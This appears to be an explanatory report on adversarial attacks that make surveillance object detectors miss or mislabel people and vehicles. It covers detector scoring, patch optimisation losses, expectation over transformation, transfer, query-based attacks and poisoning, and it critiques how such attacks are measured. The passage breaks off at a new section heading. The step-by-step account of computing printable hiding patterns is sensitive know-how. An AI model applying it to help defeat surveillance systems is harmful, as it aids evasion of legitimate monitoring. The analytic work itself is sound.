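# How altered scenes, sensors and image data cause surveillance object detectors to miss or misclassify what is there

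## What does a surveillance detector do, and where can an adversary alter what it sees?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image, draws boxes around the objects in it, and gives each box a class (person, car, aircraft) and a score. Police forces, armies, companies and arms-control analysts run detectors over footage from fixed cameras, drones and satellites because these sources produce more images than people can review. In 2013 researchers found that tiny, computed changes to an image could make the neural networks behind such systems fail. Much of the work since then has been on whether someone trying to hide a person, vehicle or building could use the same weakness against a working surveillance system. The attacks often work well in software but tend to work less well with printed patterns and real cameras, and researchers disagree about how much less.

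### From the scene to the analyst

When a drone camera photographs a car park, sunlight reflected off a car travels through some tens of metres of air to the lens, which focuses it onto the sensor. The sensor turns the light into a grid of numbers called pixels. The width of ground that one pixel covers, called the ground sample distance, depends on the optics and the altitude, and it limits how much detail of a pattern in the scene the image can record. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals for simulated drone frames at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, where a two-metre decal spans about 36 pixels. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a resolution typical of good commercial satellite imagery, the same decal would span fewer than seven.

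The camera's processor then adjusts colour and brightness, suppresses noise and compresses the image. The compressed image travels over a radio link or goes into storage. Software resizes it or cuts it into tiles, and passes it to the detector. A tracker joins the detector's boxes from successive frames into one path per object, and an analyst reviews the alerts and paths, often without opening the original frame.

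An adversary can interfere with this chain in three places.

| Where the adversary acts | Example | Access needed | What the change must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | A printed pattern on a jacket or a car roof | The object, or the ground near it | Printing, distance, angle, light and the whole camera |
| The sensor's input | Light aimed at the lens, or a film stuck over it | A line of sight to the camera, or contact with it | The camera's optics and processing |
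| The collected data | Edited pixels in a stored frame, or altered training images | A way into the network, archive or dataset | Resizing and compression |

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks mainly into physical attacks, which change the object or disturb the camera's imaging, and digital attacks, which change the pixels after capture.

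Attacks that need less access to the surveillance system are more fragile. Anyone can wear a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, but *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how to evaluate such patterns, points out that the pattern has to survive printing, camera capture, sensing noise and changes in viewpoint, distance and light. Editing a stored frame avoids most of these problems but requires breaking into the archive. An intruder could perhaps just delete the frame, so a subtle edit makes most sense where a missing frame would attract attention. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (2026), from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, treats manipulated satellite images as a threat to analysts' workflows and to policy decisions.

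The tracker and the analyst affect whether a missed detection matters. If the detector misses a car in one frame in thirty, the tracker may still follow the car without a break, and an analyst who opens that frame will see the car and notice that its roof looks odd.

### Boxes, scores and thresholds

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector's output for each object as five values: two for the box's position, two for its height and width, and a class label. Many models also compute an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object, and a score for each class. Older versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, multiply objectness by each class score, so a box with an objectness of 0.90 and a "car" score of 0.94 gets a combined "car" score of 0.85. In models without an objectness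 score, the class scores also indicate whether the box contains an object.

A detector generates far more candidate boxes than there are objects, often thousands per image. A score threshold removes the low-scoring boxes, but several high-scoring ones usually remain around the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces these duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score, discarding others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeating the process with the remaining boxes. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones.

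Some newer designs don't need NMS. According to *YOLO26* (2025), a review of the YOLO family's 2026 generation, earlier models relied on NMS, but the new one outputs non-redundant boxes directly. This removes the target of attacks that flood NMS with false boxes to slow the system down, though the score threshold remains.

Detectors also differ in how many steps they take. A one-stage detector such as YOLO or RetinaNet predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain something, then classifies each region and refines its box. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack, possibly because each of their internal features draws on a smaller area of the image, so a local disturbance spreads less. But the proposal step gives an adversary an additional target, because the second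 step can't classify a car if the first never proposes the region containing it.

Suppose a detector gives a car a score of 0.85 and the threshold is 0.50, so the car appears in the output. If an adversary puts a pattern on the roof and the score falls to 0.40, the software deletes the box, and later stages of the system don't receive the detection. A fall in objectness from 0.90 to 0.43 is enough to cause this, even if the class score stays at 0.94. The deleted box may still score far above any patch of empty asphalt.

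Shrestha and colleagues show a very similar case. In a simulated frame from 42 metres up, RetinaNet gave a pickup truck a score of 0.904. With a decal on the truck, the highest score was 0.424, below the threshold of 0.50. In the successful attacks they illustrate, the suppressed boxes scored between 0.42 and 0.49. A threshold of 0.40 would have kept all of these boxes, but it would also have caused more false alarms elsewhere.

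Vision-language models take a written request such as "locate the person" and answer with box coordinates, but many give no confidence score to threshold. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, attacked five small vision-language models and six detectors. When an attack on a YOLO model succeeded, the model returned no acceptable box in 93 to 95 per cent of cases. Two of the vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B, always returned a box, and a successful attack put it in the wrong place. This may be worse for a tracker or an analyst than a missing box, because a misplaced box looks like any other detection.

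### Average precision

Evaluators compare a detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn, and usually count a match when the IoU reaches 0.50. Suppose an image contains ten cars and the detector reports eight boxes, six of which match a car. Its precision, the share of reported boxes that are right, is 0.75. Its recall, the share of real cars that it found, is 0.60. Lowering the confidence threshold normally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises precision and recall across all confidence thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

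On COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, mAP also averages over ten IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, which makes it demanding. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report scores of 40.9 to 57.5 for the five sizes of their model. Papers define these terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues use "AP" for an average over classes at one IoU requirement and "mAP" for the average over several requirements, so figures with the same name may not be comparable between papers.

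AP can also give a misleading picture of an attack's effect, because it depends on the order of the scores, while a deployed system reports only detections that score above a set threshold. If an attack lowered the score of every car in a test set from 0.85 to 0.40, and all the false alarms stayed below 0.40, AP would not change, but a system with a threshold of 0.50 would miss every car. An attack can also lower AP by adding false alarms, without hiding any objects. Studies of attacks therefore usually also report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attack caused the intended error.

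### Why an optimised change moves a score so far

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, on three kinds of network, and people could hardly see the changes. Their examples include photographs of cars that a car classifier recognised before the change and missed after it. On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 cut accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely legible, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly.

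The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, as a toy model can illustrate. Suppose a simple car detector takes a greyscale crop of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. It multiplies each of the 10,000 pixels by a weight, sums the results to get z, and converts z to a score using 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0.85 corresponds to z = 1.73. Some weights are positive and others negative, with an average absolute value of 0.0535.

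Now change every pixel by 0.004, about one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Make the pixel darker where its weight is positive and lighter where its weight is negative. Each change lowers z by roughly 0.0002, which is nothing. All of them together lower it by

0.004 × 0.0535 × 10,000 = 2.14,

so z falls to −0.41 and the score to 0.40. With the same changes in random directions, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. The typical shift in z is then about 0.02, and the score stays at 0.85.

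In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show how small pixel changes add up in a linear model. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the weighted sum changes by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each change stays small. For neural networks, they took the directions from the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to each pixel. Changing each image by one such step caused a digit classifier to misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images.

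The same arithmetic applies to patches, which change a few pixels by a large amount. An adversary who controls only 500 of the 10,000 pixels in the toy example has to change each by 0.08 to get the same 2.14. A change of that size is visible, but it is well within what a printed pattern can produce, since the pattern can use the whole range from black to white.

Real detectors are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that adversarial images lie across many separate linear pieces of the network's function, which contradicts the assumption that the network behaves linearly around the original image. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on the cause. The toy model explains why small changes can add up, but it probably should not be used to explain more than that.

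It also leaves out an important practical difficulty. The best directions differ from image to image, but a printed pattern has to work in all of them. Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of this on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They fitted a separate two-metre patch to each of 24 simulated frames, with no limits on colour or detail. All 24 attacks succeeded, and on average 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch lost their "vehicle" label. A single patch optimised for a whole set of vehicles and views succeeded in 58 per cent of the same frames and removed the label from 6.5 per cent of the pixels outside the patch. An adversary who edits recorded images can fit a patch to each frame, but one who paints a vehicle's roof has to use the same pattern for every view.

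### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and may change. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning in a similar way, and also by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. In Woo and Lee's (2026) *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, for example, the attacker wants a car to disappear from aerial images, knows everything about the detector, and can place printed patterns on or around the car.

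A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present, usually by lowering the detector's scores for it. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is absent, by raising the scores of boxes over empty ground. A misclassification attack leaves the box in place but changes its label. If a system raises alerts for military trucks but not for buses, a military truck labeled "bus" triggers no alert, just as if the detector had missed it.

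Attacks differ in how much the adversary knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the full model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, the adversary can't see inside the model, but can send it test images and observe its outputs, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. Transfer is uneven. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues, images made to fool one digit classifier produced error rates from 2 to 87 per cent when fed to another. The term "grey-box" has no consistent meaning. Nguyen and colleagues use it for attacks with partial knowledge of the model, and Guesmi and colleagues use it for transfer attacks.

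White-box tests are useful for estimating the worst case, and Woo and Lee justify theirs on that basis. They are less informative about an adversary who has to guess which detector is in use. But many deployed systems build on public models, so a good guess is possible.

An attacker who has a perfect copy of a detector may still have no way to touch the camera or see the output. Some attacks rely on repeated queries to the system. Nguyen and colleagues cite methods that take from 50 to more than 600 queries, and each query risks discovery. A party hiding equipment from a foreign satellite normally can't query the detector at all, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

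Studies of digital attacks usually limit how much each pixel can change, so that people will not notice the alteration. Studies of patches limit the patch's area but allow any colours. Shrestha and colleagues also require their decal to fit on one flat panel of the vehicle and use only colours that a particular printer can reproduce. Results under one set of limits are weak evidence of how an attack would perform under another.

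The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the adversary changes the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the training data earlier, so that the model learns the error. In some cases the model learns a backdoor, which stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the image. Poisoning requires access to the training data, possibly years before the system goes into use, but the adversary may not need to alter the scene much later.

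*An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (Jingjie He, 2025), a conference abstract from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, names four scenarios for satellite analysis in arms control: data poisoning, model evasion, data inference and model extraction. Only the first two alter imagery. Poisoning corrupts the pictures a model learns from, and evasion corrupts the pictures it analyses. In the other two, an adversary uses the model's answers to work out what was in its training data, which might reveal the sites an agency watches, or to build a copy of the model. A copy can indirectly help with evasion, because it gives the adversary something close to white-box access to a black-box model.

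### Tests, success rates and size-matched controls

In a digital test, software inserts the pattern into image files. In a physical test, researchers make the pattern, place it in a real scene and photograph it. Titles don't reliably show which kind of test a paper contains. Liang and colleagues use "physical" in their title to describe the kind of attacker they have in mind, but they state that they applied every patch digitally. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), researchers often run physical tests unsystematically and report success rates that nobody can compare fairly.

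Even a carefully measured attack success rate can mean little on its own. A detector may miss a person wearing a patch simply because the patch covers their chest. To find out how much the optimised design contributes, researchers need a size-matched control, which is a non-adversarial pattern of the same size in the same place.

Shrestha and colleagues ran this comparison for four detectors on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles. They counted only vehicles the detector found in the clean frame. Their control was the ordinary decal design that the optimisation started from. The figures below are for the decal restricted to printable colours.

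| Detector | Missed with optimised decal | Missed with ordinary decal | Control as share of the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | about two thirds |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | just under two fifths |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | about nine tenths |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | about nine tenths |

Nearly any decal would have had about the same effect on FCOS and YOLOv8n. A paper that gave only the first column would have reported four modestly successful attacks, and readers could not have told that the decal's specific pattern contributed almost nothing to two of them.

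Subtracting the control rate from the raw rate is the simplest correction, but it can understate an attack's effect. Suppose a detector finds 100 people when there is no patch. A plain grey patch makes it miss 40 of them, and an adversarial patch makes it miss 70, including the same 40. Subtraction gives an effect of 30 percentage points, but the adversarial pattern hid half of the 60 people the detector could still find behind the grey patch. Liang and colleagues use this second calculation, counting success only among images where the model still finds the person behind a grey patch of equal size.

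Their results show that some attacks still work when a control is used. Each model faced a white-box attack with a square patch half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. YOLO11s still failed on 78.3 per cent of the remaining images, YOLO26s on 65.3 per cent and the transformer-based detector RT-DETRv2 on 61.9 per cent. These are current detectors, and the effect is far too large to be explained by the patch covering the chest, although the result is purely digital.

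The definition of failure can change an attack's success rate just as much. When Liang and colleagues required an IoU of 0.90 instead of 0.50 for a correct box, the failure rate of Qwen3-VL-2B under the same attack rose from 20.1 to 95.6 per cent. The choice of control also affects how much optimisation appears to help. On the segmentation model that Shrestha and colleagues attacked, the optimised printable decal succeeded in 12.7 per cent of cases, the ordinary decal in 0.1 per cent and a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2 per cent. The gain from optimisation is therefore 12.6 percentage points over the ordinary decal, but 4.5 over the grey square.

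## How is a pattern that hides an object computed?

Software finds a pattern that hides an object by adjusting the pattern's colours in thousands of small steps, each of which slightly lowers the detector's score. This basic procedure has changed little since 2019. Studies differ mainly in which score they lower, which viewing conditions they simulate and how many detectors they train against. These choices affect whether the pattern hides anything and whether it works on more than one detector.

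### From faint changes to printed patches

The earliest attacks changed every pixel of an image slightly, which requires access to the image file. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead made a visible change confined to one small area, which they could print as a sticker. A classifier labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. In digital tests, a picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the optimised patch.

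A classifier gives one label per image, so a patch only has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label the patch as a toaster and still find the other objects. Liu, Yang and colleagues confirmed in *DPatch* (2018) that the toaster patch left Faster R-CNN's detections intact. They pointed out that Faster R-CNN produces about 20,000 candidate regions per image, far more than such a patch can affect. They trained their own patch, also called DPatch, to make the detector treat the patch's area as the only object in the image. On a standard photograph collection, it cut mAP from 75.1 to below 2 for Faster R-CNN, and from 65.7 to below 2 for YOLO.

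Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a serious flaw in this result. The DPatch software let pixel values fall outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so the patches contained colours darker than black or brighter than white, which no printer or image file can reproduce. When Lee and Kolter kept the values within the range, DPatch lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 only from 55.4 to 39.6, little more than a random pattern did. A patch they trained with a different objective, also within the range, lowered it to 13.8.

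Most earlier physical attacks on detectors used stop signs, which all look alike. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, targeted the detection of people, who differ in clothing, build and pose. They designed a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body. Their loss has three parts, and Woo and Lee's 2026 patches for cars use a loss with the same three.

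### One round of the optimisation

Thys and colleagues began with a patch of random colours and photographs of pedestrians. They ran their target detector, YOLOv2, on the photographs and kept the boxes it drew around people, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

In each round, the software pastes the current patch onto every person in the images, at a fixed position relative to the person's bounding box. It rotates and resizes the patch by random amounts, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. The detector then processes the altered images and outputs its scores. The software computes the gradient of these scores for each pixel of the patch, shifts the pixels in the direction that lowers the scores, and starts the next round. The detector's weights stay fixed throughout.

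The random changes are there because the attacker can't know how the camera will record the patch. Optimising for the average effect over such changes is called expectation over transformation (EOT). In its general form, the attacker looks for the patch P that minimises

E over x and t of [ L( f( A(P, x, t) ) ) ].

Here x is a training image, t is a random transformation, and f is the detector. A is the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it into the image. L is the loss, which is low when the attack succeeds. E is the average over many images and transformations, so the result is a single pattern for all scenes.

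Suppose a detector scores a car at 0.85 in each of three views. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.05 from straight above but only to 0.80 in the other two views, for an average of 0.55. Pattern B lowers it to 0.40 in all three, so B ranks better under EOT. If the threshold is 0.50, B also hides the car in every view, but a low average doesn't guarantee this. Pattern C, with scores of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, ranks better than B because its average is 0.30, even though the detector still finds the car in one view.

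Training also prepares a patch only for the changes it includes. Thys and colleagues always pasted their patch at the centre of the person, and most of its failures came when it was off-centre. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues trained seven of their eight patches without random transformations. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed its effect completely. Their results didn't improve when they added random resizing to the training, though it should help with this problem.

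More varied training doesn't always make a patch more effective, and the evidence can depend on the measure. Woo and Lee trained patches with and without simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in light. They concluded that simulated weather doesn't help, because the patches trained with it lowered objectness scores by less. But in the same digital tests, the weather-trained patches lowered the detector's mAP by more in all three placements. For the roof patch in ordinary conditions, mAP was 4.1 with weather training and 6.0 without. A success rate at a fixed threshold would better show which patches hide more cars.

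### What the loss contains

For each training image, Woo and Lee minimise

L(P) = S + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P),

where S is the highest objectness score in the image. NPS is a non-printability score, TV is the total variation between neighbouring pixels, and δ and γ set the weight of these two terms.

The first term uses the highest score because if only one candidate box were suppressed, non-maximum suppression would keep another over the same car. The optimisation always lowers the score of whichever box is currently highest, so the scores of all the boxes gradually fall.

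Thys and colleagues compared three choices for this first term: the class score for "person", the objectness score, and the product of the two. As a control, they also tested a patch of random noise of the same size. In all of these tests, they added the patches to the images digitally.

| Patch | People the detector still found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Optimised to lower the class score | 77.6% |
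| Optimised to lower the product | 39.3% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.5% |

The first row is 100 per cent because the detector's own boxes on the clean images served as the correct answers. Assuming that each patch also hid everyone the noise patch hid, the objectness patch hid about 70 per cent of the people still detectable behind noise, and the class-score patch hid only 11 per cent. Thys and colleagues found that lowering the "person" score tends to make the detector assign the person to another class. One of their patches, optimised on the product of the two scores, looked like a teddy bear to both people and the detector. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector that has no teddy bear class.

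An attacker can lower the objectness score only if the detector outputs one explicitly, which is partly why Woo and Lee picked YOLOv3. Against other detectors, the attacker has to lower the class scores instead.

The printability term adds up, over all the pixels in the patch, the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour a printer can produce:

NPS(P) = Σ over pixels p of min over printable colours c of |p − c|.

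If the darkest grey a printer can produce has a value of 0.1, a pure black pixel adds 0.1 to the sum, and a mid-grey pixel that the printer can match adds nothing. Without this term, the optimisation may rely on colours that change when printed. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because neither Thys and colleagues nor Woo and Lee tested a patch without the term. Brown and colleagues left it out, and suggested that this might explain why their printed patch was less effective against a commercial phone app. The term accounts only for the printer, not for glare or the camera's colour processing.

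The smoothness term measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours below and to the right:

TV(P) = Σ over i, j of √( (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ).

The smoothness term is zero for a patch of one colour and large for one that looks like television static. Woo and Lee varied the term's weight for a set of strips placed around a car. Without the term, the strips lowered objectness by 33 per cent on average. With a moderate weight, they lowered it by about 80 per cent. The heaviest weight left the strips an almost uniform colour, and they lowered objectness by 47 per cent.

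The first of these figures is surprising, because a penalty restricts the optimisation, and these tests involved no printer or camera. The penalty probably helps because fine static averages out when software shrinks the patch to fit a small car, while larger areas of colour survive. The benefit varies between detectors, though. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, removed the smoothness term from their own patch and measured mAP, which is lower when the attack is stronger. The score rose from 29.3 to 37.8 on Faster R-CNN and from 23.6 to 25.0 on YOLOv5, but barely changed on an older detector called SSD.

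### Hiding an object or disrupting the whole image

Lowering objectness makes the boxes over an object disappear. Lee and Kolter's patch does something quite different. During training, a detector's total loss measures all of its errors together, and the developers adjust the weights to reduce it. Lee and Kolter instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the patch to increase the loss:

maximise over P: E over x, y and t of [ J( f( A(P, x, t) ), y ) ],

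where y stands for the correct boxes and labels and J is the total loss. The patch doesn't have to touch the objects it affects. In the digital tests it appeared at random places in the image, and mAP still fell by three quarters. Lee and Kolter think that DPatch did worse under the same conditions because a detector can satisfy DPatch's objective by recognising the patch, while still finding everything else.

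The total loss rises both when the detector misses a real object and when it reports one that isn't there, and the optimisation does not distinguish between these errors. In Faster R-CNN the loss has four parts: one for class labels, one for objectness and two for box positions. Hartnett and colleagues tracked all four as they trained their patches with Lee and Kolter's method. The label loss grew most and the objectness loss also grew substantially, while one position loss hardly moved and the other fell. In their examples, the detector drew many false boxes on the patches and sometimes also missed real objects elsewhere in the image.

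False boxes can account for most of a fall in mAP. In one study, a detector trained on drone images of a single military vehicle had an mAP of 0.71 and an average recall of 0.77. With the smaller of two digital patches, mAP fell to 0.14, but recall fell only to 0.74. The detector still drew boxes around the vehicle almost as often as before, and most of the drop in mAP came from false boxes with high scores. These recall figures include boxes with low scores, so the scores for some of the vehicles may have fallen below the threshold used in practice.

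On a second detector, trained on aerial photographs of cars, the larger patch did suppress real detections. Recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01 with this patch, and to 0.38 with a random patch of the same size. So the total-loss method can hide objects, but its objective doesn't ensure that it will.

This makes the method a poor choice for hiding the object that carries the patch. Hartnett and colleagues point out that a patch on a jeep's roof may suppress the detector's box for the jeep but produce several false boxes on the same roof. The analyst then receives an alert at the place the adversary wanted to hide, and anyone who opens the frame will see the jeep even if the label is wrong.

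A patch some distance away could draw detections away from the object, although Lee and Kolter found that their printed patch had less influence on objects farther from it. The false boxes would also attract attention to the area. An adversary could use them as decoys or to overload analysts with false alarms, but these are appearing attacks. Lowering the object's own score makes more sense for concealment.

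### How much an attacker needs to know

All of these calculations require the detector's weights. An attacker who doesn't have them can train the patch on another model, called a surrogate. The patch may also work on the original detector, because models trained on similar images tend to respond to similar features.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much less effective an attack becomes with each piece of information the attacker lacks. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and it labelled 73 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. They then attacked it under five assumptions about how much the attacker knew.

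| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The full model, including its weights | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 63 | 10% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| The architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

The attacker with no inside knowledge achieved 85 per cent of the effect of the attacker with the full model. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 10 per cent, so even this attack left the classifier nearly useless. The one-point gap between the attacker with only the data and the attacker with only the architecture is too small to show which is more valuable.

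The experiment made things easy for the attacker in several ways, so these figures don't show that secrecy is almost worthless as a protection for surveillance detectors. The images were only 32 pixels square, and the attack changed every pixel, which an adversary with a printed patch can't do. The classifier was small and well below the accuracy of published models. It gave one label per image, so the attack had no candidate boxes to suppress. The attacker's training data also came from the same collection as the defender's, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may have made the surrogate very similar to the target. Blurring the surrogate's training images to make the data less alike weakened the attack by only two points, but this was a mild test because the original images were so similar. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration and recommend that the US military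 measure attack rates on the models it uses.

Not knowing the target model weakens an attack more when the target is a detector. Nguyen and colleagues built attacks that made faint changes to whole images, one on each of seven detectors, and ran each attack against all seven. On average, mAP fell by 22 per cent of its original value when the attack was built on the target model and by 7 per cent when it was built on another model. The loss varied widely. A small version of YOLOv3 lost 43 per cent of its mAP to an attack built on itself, but only 4 per cent on average to attacks built on the others. A model that is vulnerable to attacks built on itself may therefore be fairly safe from an attacker who can't obtain a copy.

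Results conflict on how well patches transfer between detectors. Liu and colleagues reported almost perfect transfer, with a patch trained on Faster R-CNN cutting YOLO's mAP from 65.7 to 0.02. But according to Lee and Kolter, these patches contained impossible colours. The patch that Thys and colleagues trained on YOLOv2 did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### Training against several models

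Attackers can improve transfer by training a patch on several models at once. They replace the loss for one detector with a weighted sum, Σ αₘ Lₘ(P), where Lₘ is the loss on model m and αₘ is its weight. This keeps the patch from depending on the quirks of one network, much as EOT keeps it from depending on one camera angle. Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. The patch fooled the fifth classifier, but it had to be much larger than an attack on a known model and a single image would need. On the phone app, which they had not trained against, a patch had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

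Zhu and colleagues trained a patch called AdvAD on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, with weights that adjust during training. They tested it digitally on SSD, which they had not used in training, and compared it with plain squares and with patches trained on a single model.

| Patch | mAP of SSD, the unseen detector |
|---|---|
| Plain white square | 52.1 |
| AdvPatch, trained on YOLOv5 | 37.5 |
| T-SEA, trained on YOLOv5 | 40.1 |
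| AdvAD, trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 32.1 |

By this measure, a patch trained on one model already transfers fairly well, and training on a second model adds about five points. The adjustable weights contribute almost nothing. Removing them raised mAP by 0.1 to 0.4 points in tests by Zhu and colleagues, who nevertheless describe the weighting as important.

Adding models can also make the patch less effective against an individual model, because its pattern is a compromise between them. A patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD reduced SSD's mAP to 21.0. Adding Faster R-CNN to the training raised that figure to 30.7, only slightly lower than with the patch trained without SSD.

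T-SEA (transfer-based self-ensemble attack) is a 2023 method for an attacker who has only one model. Collecting several good detectors for the same task can be difficult and expensive. Self-ensembling instead creates variety by randomly changing the training images, the model and the patch itself. A patch that still works after all these changes probably relies less on details that only one network has. Zhu and colleagues similarly blank out a random square of the patch during training, which spreads the effect over the whole pattern. Without this step, mAP on SSD was one point higher, meaning the attack was slightly weaker. In their comparison, T-SEA did slightly worse than the simpler AdvPatch, but this is weak evidence against self-ensembling because they were testing a rival to their own method.

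### Attacks that use only the detector's scores

An attacker who can submit images to a detector and read its scores doesn't need a surrogate model. The software makes many small random changes to the patch, submits each version, and records which changes lower the score. It then combines those changes to estimate the gradient's direction. This takes many queries.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this number with a method called PatchBandit, which learns which parts of the image are promising for the patch and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attack counts as successful if the score of the image's top-scoring class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at or below 0.10. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5 per cent of images against YOLOv5, with patches covering a median of 8.3 per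 cent of the image.

These attacks are easier than hiding a vehicle with a printed pattern, because PatchBandit fits a new patch to each image. MohajerAnsari and colleagues cite an earlier score-only method that took about 110,000 queries to produce one reusable patch. An attack can also count as successful when the detector still finds the object but mislabels it. In one of their examples, a boat with a score of 0.91 became a cat with a score of 0.92. Their rule for success also doesn't subtract the effect of covering the object, which could be considerable, since a patch on 8.3 per cent of an image can cover most of a small object.

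The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives a median of 49 queries for YOLOv5, but the results table gives 1,079. For Faster R-CNN, the paper reports success on 89.7 per cent of images and a drop in score of 0.075. If nine attacks in ten lowered the score by at least 0.25, the typical drop can't be that small. The YOLOv5 success rate doesn't have this problem, but the claim that the attack needs very few queries is doubtful.

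### Newer detectors as targets

Most of the detectors in these studies are convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Transformer-based detectors such as DETR relate distant parts of the image directly. Open-vocabulary detectors such as GLIP and Grounding DINO learn from images paired with text and can detect objects that a user describes in words. An attacker who trains a patch on an old public YOLO model may well find that the target system uses a transformer-based or open-vocabulary detector instead.

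In the cross-tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks built on other models lowered DETR's mAP by an average of 7.9 per cent and GLIP's by 4.6 per cent. In a separate test on 5,000 images, with attacks built on two to four models, GLIP and Grounding DINO each lost less than 10 per cent. Attacks built on more models did more damage, but newer detectors consistently lost less than older ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that new architectures and larger training sets may explain the newer detectors' smaller losses.

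DETR's result may be due more to the attack than to the detector. An attack built with full knowledge of DETR lowered its mAP by only 8.0 per cent, almost the same as attacks built on other models. The attacks made faint changes and were limited to ten updates, so the test can't show much about whether a stronger attack would transfer to DETR.

Patches are much stronger, and transformer-based detectors are clearly vulnerable to them. PatchBandit succeeded on 59.1 per cent of images against the transformer-based YOLOS and 77.5 per cent against YOLOv5. Liang and colleagues' white-box patches also defeated RT-DETRv2 in most cases. But both attacks worked directly on the target model, so neither result shows that a patch trained on a convolutional detector would fool a transformer.

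The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B held up much better than the YOLO models in Liang and colleagues' tests, at least under the usual overlap requirement. The attacker again had full access. An attacker who had to guess which vision-language model was in use would presumably do worse.

The size of the object may matter as much as the architecture. In Nguyen and colleagues' transfer tests, older detectors lost 10 to 20 percentage points more mAP on small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) than on larger ones. The gap was narrower for newer detectors but still significant. A car in satellite imagery at 30 centimetres per pixel is about 15 pixels long, well within the small category. But these attacks could change every pixel in the image, whereas a patch on the car's roof could change only a few dozen.

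## Can printed patterns hide people and vehicles from cameras near the ground?

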